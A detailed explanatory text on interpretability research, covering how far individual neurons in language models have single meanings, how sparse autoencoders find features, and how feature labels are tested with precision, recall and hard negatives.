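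Two changes made the circuits much smaller than in earlier work. The first was to measure each neuron's activation before the output weights combine it with the others. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole MLP layer, whose coordinates are arbitrary in the same way as those of the residual stream. Measuring the neurons themselves shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100. The second change was to estimate each neuron's contribution with a method called RelP instead of integrated gradients, a standard method that averages a neuron's effect over several steps between the two sentences and can be noisy in deep models. RelP treats the nonlinear operations as fixed at their values for the current sentence, so one backward pass gives every contribution.

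With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The circuits were as small as those built from SAE directions, and the researchers report further support from two Gemma models. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the answer by steering them.

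This is good evidence that neurons are usable units for some behaviours, but weaker evidence that each has one meaning. Small circuits only require that few neurons matter for the task being tested. A neuron that matters for plural subjects may also respond to chess notation, which would go unnoticed because the test sentences contain no chess. After about 20 hours of work, *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, concluded with reasonable confidence that small groups of neurons act as choke points for particular outputs, and with less confidence that a person could say what those neurons mean.

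### Cammarata's case that neurons are clean

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to introduce the cat-and-car neuron in 2020 and had started the GPT-2 XL project, and he now thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion from both. The blogger thezvi reprints long passages of the essay in *I Can See Everything*. In one passage, Cammarata describes going back to the grid of cat and car images and asking, for the first time, what single thing they might show. He almost immediately saw a V shape.

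A pointed cat face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain this shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push it in the other direction. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The flames are perhaps the most persuasive evidence that the neuron responds to the shape itself, since they share no parts with cats or cars.

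The V-shape reading does not fully replace the earlier one. The 2020 description included furry legs, which don't obviously form a V. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat than to an equally V-shaped roof, then the V shape explains how the two meanings are related but does not fully describe what the neuron detects.

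Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing and, as training goes on, comes to detect related things as well. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might call the neuron polysemantic, although each step follows from the one before.

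Unrelated things can share a neuron under superposition because they seldom occur together, while under recursive generalization things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata thinks recursive generalization explains most cases. He writes that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, some of the "dog" neurons that seemed to hold a hidden car signal in 2020 may have been detecting a pose.

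He also describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some web addresses in an encoded format and on some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". The Bengali text turned out to have the same connection. He argues that in cases like this, calling a neuron "polysemantic" means that the observer has not yet found a good explanation. The cause can be poor tools or a badly trained network.

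He proposes many concepts that a person would not think to look for. One neuron, for example, is supposed to track a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as control flow. On this view, a neuron is best understood by what it lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks.

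Allowing such concepts makes it easier to find real meanings that earlier researchers missed, but also easier to invent false ones. Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. But an ingenious reader can nearly always find something that the items on such a list share, and many things made in Italy are not on this one. A proposed meaning needs to predict what the neuron does on texts that nobody used to come up with it, including texts on which the neuron should not fire. The V-shape reading makes such predictions, so the flames and the snail's shell are some evidence for it.

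### Why 1.7% and 90% are not like for like

The essay gives two estimates for language models. Cammarata used current AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports. The other estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity, called poles, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

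| Estimate | Model | What the researchers counted | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An explanation's predictions correlate with the activations above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

thezvi notes that the step from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The model is different, to begin with. Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons, so some of the increase may be a real difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. Comparing the two estimates for GPT-2 XL avoids this problem, and chance is not a serious one either, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

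Counting poles instead of whole neurons also makes the standard easier to meet. GPT-2's activation function never falls below about −0.17, so its neurons in practice have only a positive end. Qwen3-32B's gated neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron whose positive end fires on legal language and whose negative end fires on recipes would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two ends of a neuron are independent, both ends are clean in 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons still have two jobs. Independence is only an assumption, and the ends may often be opposites, such as pointed and round shapes, which one description could cover.

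The largest difference is in the standard. The 2023 project required a short explanation to predict activations token by token, whereas "one main job" allows for exceptions. For example, a neuron might be active on 10 tokens out of 100, always at the same strength. If an explanation correctly picks out seven of them, misses three, and wrongly predicts activity on three others, the correlation between predicted and actual activity is (7 × 87 − 3 × 3)/900, or 0.67. This neuron fails the 2023 test, although many people would say that it has one main job with a few exceptions.

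The share of neurons that people judge understandable depends heavily on how strict the test is. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to look quickly at examples for random neurons, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They found an understandable theme for about 35% of neurons in an ordinary transformer, and for about 60% in one with a different activation function. This looser test, used before the OpenAI project, gave estimates far above 1.7%. An increase from 35% to 70% or 90% would still be worthwhile, but much less dramatic than an increase from 1.7%.

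A fair comparison would apply both standards to the same neurons. Researchers could score the new explanations of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with the 2023 procedure, including on random text. They could also secretly swap explanations between neurons and test how readily judges accept a description of "one main job" for a neuron it doesn't describe. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) points out that the essay offers a working hypothesis and separates its observations from its speculation.

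### What a main job leaves out

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's idea of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

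Cammarata thinks that a neuron with two or three related meanings is one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and that the grouping probably causes the network no trouble. Even if so, it can cause trouble for a person using the neuron. Lies and fiction are closely related, for example, and a neuron might fire on both, but somebody monitoring a model for deception would need to tell them apart. Cammarata partly concedes this, writing that "deception" is only a first approximation and that the parts behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure. To find that structure, Cammarata would map the whole network instead of searching for a deception neuron.

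Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4% that remain unexplained would number between 65,000 and 130,000. The other poles may also have meanings beyond their main jobs, as some neurons in the toy models did, where the strongest activations hid the weaker meanings. In thezvi's summary, Cammarata's claim allows for small offshoots and some use of low activations. If networks use those low activations for unrelated features, superposition could be widespread even if most neurons have one main job.

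Nanda also objects that neurons can have effects in combination that can't be predicted from their separate labels. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. With 1.6 million neurons, there are more than a trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. The "social security" neurons in Pythia are a harmless example of a combination that carries information its individual neurons don't.

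The essay argues that understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so the remaining neurons should become easier to explain. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced give this some support, because they connect neurons to one another and to an output, and the results held up without matched pairs of sentences. But subject–verb agreement has a known right answer that researchers can measure, and they have no such measurement to start from for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Wrong explanations can also support each other for a while.

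The answer may also depend on the type of model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide each MLP layer into groups of neurons, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Cammarata found roughly similar results in dense models and mixtures of experts, including models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. However, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found much less polysemanticity in mixtures of experts than in dense models in its probing experiments, and suggests treating a whole expert as the unit to explain. The two results may conflict, or the probes may detect secondary meanings that a count of main jobs ignores.

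Even perfect labels for every neuron would cover only the MLP layers. Before the essay appeared, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considered those layers fairly sparse and tractable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he expected attention and the residual stream to need their own tools. The residual stream has no neurons to label, so researchers have to search for directions to learn which concepts it holds.

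## How are features found inside a large model?

Researchers find most candidate features by dictionary learning. They collect many activations from one place in a model and look for a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from which they can rebuild each activation by adding only a few entries. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed the method in the 1990s to model how neurons in the brain respond to natural images. The method suits language models if the superposition hypothesis is right, because each activation is then a sum of a few features from a very large set.

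In 2023 two teams reported good results on transformers with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple form of dictionary learning. Hoagy Cunningham and co-workers published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*.

The Anthropic team first tried to train models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82, if the neuron fires only on the first feature, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it fires on the first two. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is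 in superposition. The team then left the model unchanged and analysed its activations after training.

### Collecting, encoding and decoding

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and save the activation at each token. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this step at layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Goodfire shuffled the saved activations before training a dictionary on them, because neighbouring tokens from the same text resemble one another. A dictionary trained on chat transcripts worked better for a chatbot than one trained on web pages, perhaps because some influential features occur only on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

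The SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength for each entry i of the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where x is the saved activation. This is the same calculation that a neuron performs. The second layer, the decoder, uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts w, b, d and c to minimise the average of

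L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, discourages using many entries at once, and λ sets how strongly. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could reduce the penalty just by making every strength tiny and every direction correspondingly long. After training, each entry with its direction is a dictionary feature, found without researchers specifying which concepts to look for.

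### An example with three directions

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and a trained dictionary has three directions of length 1: law (1, 0), football (0, 1) and chess (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's weights are the same as the directions, each bias b is −0.5, c is zero and λ is 1. For a text with law at strength 4, x is (4, 0). The law feature is then 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Football and chess come to −0.5 and −2.9, and the ReLU sets both to zero.

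| In the text | x | Law, football, chess | x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law at 4 | (4, 0) | 3.5, 0, 0 | (3.5, 0) | 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Law at 4, football at 3 | (4, 3) | 3.5, 2.5, 0 | (3.5, 2.5) | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.50 |
| Law at 4, chess at 5 | (1, −4) | 0.5, 0, 2.1 | (−0.76, −1.68) | 8.48 | 2.6 | 11.08 |
| Law at 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

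The results for the first two texts are roughly right, even though there are more features than coordinates. The result for the third is poor because the law and chess directions partly cancel. Strengths of 4 and 5 would rebuild this activation exactly, with a loss of only 9, but the encoder doesn't find them because it has to compute every strength in a single step.

A slower algorithm could search for the best feature strengths for each activation separately. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods and decided against them, partly because an SAE is easier to scale to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model can't use. An SAE is built much like one of the model's MLP layers, so it should have about the same power to separate overlapping features.

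### What the L1 penalty distorts

In the table, the law feature has a true strength of 4 but comes out as 3.5. More training would not fix this, because when law alone is active at strength f, the loss is (4 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 3.5. This weakening is called shrinkage. For any λ, a feature active alone comes out λ/2 too weak, or disappears if its true strength is below λ/2, as happens with the faint legal text in the last row. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow.

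In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured this shrinkage. They froze a trained dictionary and its choice of active features for each activation, then recalculated the features' strengths to give the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average. But the correction closed only part of the gap to the best SAEs, so shrinkage was not the only problem.

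The L1 penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates, since two copies of a feature, each at strength ½, add the same penalty as one at strength 1. Goodfire often found such "echo" features in its dictionary.

OpenAI's alternative, TopK, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest readings for each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error alone. With the biases removed, the text about law and football has readings of 4, 3 and −4.8. TopK with k = 2 would keep the 4 and the 3 unchanged, but with k = 1 it would lose football. The value of k is the same for every token, however much the token's text contains. Gao and colleagues think this fixed k is probably not ideal.

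BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens. With a limit of three across the first two texts in the table, it would keep law in the first text and both law and football in the second. In use, a model may have to process a token on its own, so BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold estimated beforehand.

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. It leaves readings above the threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero, so with a threshold of 0.5 the law reading of 4 would stay at 4. Because the output jumps at the threshold, training has to use an approximate slope. Gated SAEs also avoid shrinkage, by calculating separately which features are active and how strong they are.

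Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to stop broad features from breaking up into narrow ones as the dictionary grows. They do this by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. A dictionary of 16,000 features might have to rebuild each activation three times, using only its first 1,000 features, then its first 4,000, then all of them. The loss adds up the errors of all three attempts. The first 1,000 features therefore have to be useful without the others, which encourages them to represent general concepts and leaves specialised concepts to the later features.

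None of these designs is best on every measure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They report that BatchTopK rebuilds activations better than TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU on one Gemma model. They also describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50. Researchers can't measure this rate on a real language model, because they don't know its true features.

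Better reconstruction does not guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could hold a direction for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but explain nothing. Goodfire kept the older ReLU design with its L1 penalty because TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries seemed to contain some features that were active very often, and it did not have time to check whether this mattered.

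### Transcoders and crosscoders

An ordinary SAE reconstructs its input activation. It can suggest which features are present at one point in the model, but not how a layer computed them. A transcoder is trained to predict a component's output from its input, usually for an MLP layer. If m(x) is the layer's output, the error to minimise is |m(x) − x̂|² instead of |x − x̂|². Each transcoder feature has input weights and an output direction, as a neuron does, so researchers can use these features in place of neurons when tracing a calculation from layer to layer.

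A crosscoder works with several layers at once. Each layer has its own encoder weights and its own decoder directions, but all of them share one set of strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σ wᵢˡ · xˡ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the layers l. The design is meant for features that a model builds up over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 finds only the part that layers up to 19 have written. Goodfire suspects that this is why some of its features were easy to steer while others that looked very similar had little or no effect, since later layers would go on adding the untouched part. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning, by giving each version its own weights and checking which features both versions use.

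### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. During training, some features stopped firing. The team periodically reset these dead features to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly.

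One of the 4,096 features fired on Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The closest matching feature in a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a correlation of 0.91 with this one, which is good evidence that the feature was not an accident of one training run.

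It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic published the paper on its website in May 2024, and it has been on the preprint server arXiv since May 2026.

The team trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than the MLP layers, so training takes less compute, and it collects the output of all earlier layers, which should help the SAEs find features spread over several of them. The researchers chose the middle because they expected the most abstract features there. The SAEs' training data contained no images and none of the conversation format used to fine-tune Claude, yet some features also responded to pictures of the things they responded to in text.

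| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 12 times as many working features. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Nobody knows how much of the remaining variance, up to 35%, matters for how the model works.

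To plan the largest run, Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller SAEs. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law with the amount of compute. The best numbers of features and training steps also grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. These laws predict training loss, which the team used as a stand-in for interpretability while acknowledging that it is imperfect. For example, replacing the L1 penalty with another function improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to understand.

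Larger dictionaries also contained features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues thought that one layer probably contained orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They also thought that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

### GPT-4 and the open dictionaries

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues described a TopK dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it for 40 billion tokens on the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its features were dead, compared with up to 90% in experiments without countermeasures. Most of the reduction came from initializing each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction and adding a second training objective that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

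Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the unexplained share of the variance from the number of features in the dictionary and the number active per token. With 32 active, the formula gives about 36% for a million features and 30% for 16 million. About 20% would remain however large the dictionary became. They had not expected this remainder, and suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or some structure that a sparse sum can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

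Another way to judge a dictionary is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The GPT-4 dictionary preserved 98.2% of performance when compared with setting the activations to zero. But setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with equally good predictions, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. *Towards Monosemanticity* used the zero comparison for its one-layer model, where the dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

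Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on them. As an alternative, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model, with an online demonstration on Neuronpedia. Gemma Scope 2 followed for the Gemma 3 models.

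Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including two mixture-of-experts models. Its TopK dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active per token, and almost none of the features are dead. Most of the dictionaries are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries, trained on public data, for the assistant versions of Qwen3. These cover the outputs of the attention and MLP layers as well as the residual stream.

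A few tokens have enormous activations, which makes the quality of these collections harder to compare. In some Qwen models, these are mostly the first token of each text. Squared errors give such tokens a huge weight, so the Qwen team removed the most extreme activations before training. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the team did not specify the cut-off, and the Gemma and Llama collections instead leave out tokens that mark the start, end or padding of a text. The study also measured two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B on the same text. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 features active per token, and the other left 19% with 76, so doubling the number of active features removed less than a fifth of the error.

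### Finding the feature for a given concept

A finished dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions. The simplest way to find the feature for a concept is to give the model a text about it and see which features fire most strongly. Templeton and colleagues tried this with the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest feature was one for the bridge itself. Next came features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and for famous landmarks. All five features fit this text, so more examples are needed to tell which one matches the concept.

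On many prompts the strongest features concern punctuation or grammar, so researchers contrast prompts that contain the concept with similar ones that do not. Templeton and colleagues kept the features that were active on every positive prompt and on none of the negative ones. Some features fired on nearly any image, so for images they removed those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. For larger sets of prompts, *Qwen-Scope* recommends comparing each feature's average activation on the two sets and taking the features with the largest difference. The choice of negative examples matters a great deal, because if all the examples of deception are dialogues and all the honest ones are news reports, the selected feature may represent dialogue rather than deception.

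With labelled examples, researchers can also test how well each feature works as a classifier. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that did best on each. The best features improved as the SAE trained, although training never used the labels. To find a feature for insecure code in Claude, Templeton and colleagues fitted a classifier to the activity of many features on secure and vulnerable programs.

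Searching by label is quicker. A language model labels every feature, as GPT-4 did with the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a user searches the labels for a word such as "deception". This search misses whatever the labels leave out. Goodfire reports that some of its most influential features fired on punctuation or special tokens, and that Claude's labels described those tokens rather than the information the model had stored there.

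Once researchers have found one relevant feature, its neighbours in the dictionary are worth checking. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were somewhat further away.

These methods find features that respond to a concept, while attribution looks for features that contribute to a particular answer. A researcher chooses two possible next tokens and estimates how much each feature contributes to the difference between the tokens' scores, much as Arora and colleagues did for neurons. Setting a feature to zero and running the rest of the model measures its actual effect, but this requires a separate run for each feature.

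Templeton and colleagues tested attribution on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany". The five features with the largest actual effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are close to the steps a person would take. Ranking by activation would have hidden some of these, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Of the ten features with the largest effects, eight were in the top ten by attribution but only three by activation.

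As a check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features no longer did, as we would expect if the features were specific steps and not just general associations with Bryant. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, attribution mainly found features for the input or output words, perhaps because the model carried out the intermediate steps before or after the middle layer.

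Finding a concept with a dictionary can take fewer examples than finding it with a probe. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature, subtracting the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most. The probes might have done better with more examples, and the researchers don't claim that dictionaries are better in general.

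### Are features clearer than neurons?

Templeton and colleagues checked whether features in the SAE's million-feature dictionary were copies of single neurons, which was possible because the residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP layer. They compared the activations of a random subset of features with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected a random set of these pairs and found that the feature and neuron had almost nothing in common in meaning.

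Most features are therefore not copies of single neurons, but each may still be built from fairly few neurons. If a feature were the sum of 12 equally strong and independent neurons, its correlation with each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, which is within the limit.

Nobody would have found the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model by reading neurons one at a time. At least 27 neurons had a sizeable weight in the feature's direction, and the neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had a single such example.

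To test whether features are also easier to understand than neurons, one of these researchers rated 162 features and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it.

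Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained each one and predicted its activations, as in OpenAI's test on GPT-2 XL. Its predictions were significantly more accurate on average for the features. In a separate test of specificity, Opus rated how well the text that activated each feature or neuron fitted the explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The features again scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer.

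These results suggest that dictionary features are easier to label than neurons, partly because of how SAEs are trained. Training pushes each feature to stay at zero on most tokens, which makes its activity easier to describe. Neurons aren't trained this way, and a neuron with one main function and a lot of weak background activity would score badly on a test that includes weak activations. Cammarata's higher estimates for neurons also came from newer AI tools than Claude 3 Opus. Running those tools on neurons and dictionary features from the same model would show how much of the gap remains.

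## How can one tell whether a feature's label is right?

A label such as "errors in code" is a hypothesis about a dictionary feature. Several other labels usually fit the texts that strongly activate the feature, so a researcher has to find texts where the labels imply different activations and check how strongly the feature activates on them.

Templeton and colleagues tested possible labels by hand for one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on a line of Python containing the misspelt variable name "rihgt". The feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, so it wasn't a general feature for typing errors. Nor was it limited to typing errors in code, since it also fired on a division by zero.

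The label "Errors in code" passed these tests, and the researchers then checked whether the feature affected the output. When they forced the feature to a high value on a correct program, Claude made up an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted the result the program would have given without the bug. They did not claim that the feature covers every kind of error, and suspect that other features cover the rest.

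### Scoring labels automatically

Nobody can test millions of features this way by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a label and then predict the feature's activity from it. OpenAI did this for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, using a method called simulation scoring, in which the model predicts the neuron's activity as a number for every token.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and co-workers proposed two tests that need less. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In detection, the model must pick out the texts that contain a token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the feature fires on the tokens marked in each text.

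*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical detection test. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a feature. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used the label to judge whether each of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths, and the other half were random texts that did not. The score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing gives about 0.5.

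### A label that fits only the strongest activations

Suppose researchers run a model on 100,000 passages, of which 2,000 are about chess. One feature fires on 4,000 of the passages, and a language model labels it "chess" after reading the 15 on which it fires most strongly.

| Activation of the feature | About chess | Not about chess | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 passages | 100 | 0 | 100% |
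| Next 900 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| Weakest 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 17% |
| All 4,000 active passages | 1,200 | 2,800 | 30% |
| 96,000 silent passages | 800 | 95,200 | 0.8% |

The label fits every passage that the labeller saw. Over the whole range of activations, its specificity is 30%, because only 1,200 of the 4,000 active passages are about chess. Its sensitivity is 60%, because the feature fires on 1,200 of the 2,000 chess passages. Perhaps the feature responds to any contest between two opponents, and most strongly to chess.

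Statisticians call these two measures precision and recall. They use "specificity" for a different measure, the share of passages without the concept that also don't activate the feature. Here that would be 95,200 out of 98,000, or 97%, a high score even though the label is poor.

The detection test would catch this label. Only about 15 of the 50 active passages would be about chess, so the judge would get the other 35 wrong and the score would be about 0.65. But the test would barely detect poor sensitivity. If another feature fired on only 200 of the chess passages, perhaps those about endgames, and on nothing else, it would miss nine chess passages in ten. The label "chess" would still score 0.99, because fewer than 2% of the feature's silent passages are about chess and a random sample of 50 would contain about one. A deception feature with the same fault would pass the test even though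 it stayed silent on most deceptive passages.

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity over the whole range of activations. Unlike Arabic script, an abstract concept has no fixed set of tokens to count, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 to 3, and checked some of the ratings by hand. They picked the four features because their labels were straightforward, so the results don't represent the whole dictionary.

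Opus rated the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the labels, but consistency fell as activations weakened. A weak activation may reflect lower model confidence that the concept is present, or a text about something related. It may also result from interference between features, a fault in the SAE, or a slightly wrong label.

The team was not very worried about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones influence the model's behaviour most. They had also found that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. However, this also lowers sensitivity. In the chess example, ignoring the weakest 3,000 passages would raise specificity from 30% to 70% but cut sensitivity from 60% to 35%.

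They only spot-checked sensitivity. Measuring it properly requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, which they found hard to generate. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label. If so, its failure to activate on a matching text is a reason to narrow the label.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that lacks the concept but closely resembles texts that have it, so a rival label would wrongly predict that the feature fires. The typos in English prose were hard negatives for "errors in code". Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that fires on a function called "bar" when the function adds numbers, but not when it multiplies them. Both programs use the same name, so the feature can't be responding to the name alone.

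The right controls depend on what the label describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still track that contrast when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced.

Hard negatives also help to separate features with similar meanings. One feature might fire on contracts and another on court reports. The label "legal language" would score close to 1 for both, because few randomly chosen texts that don't activate either feature are legal. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a more general test from McCann (2026) for "descriptive collision", which checks whether a feature's description also fits unrelated features. Testing a label on texts that activate neighbouring features would expose both kinds of overlap.

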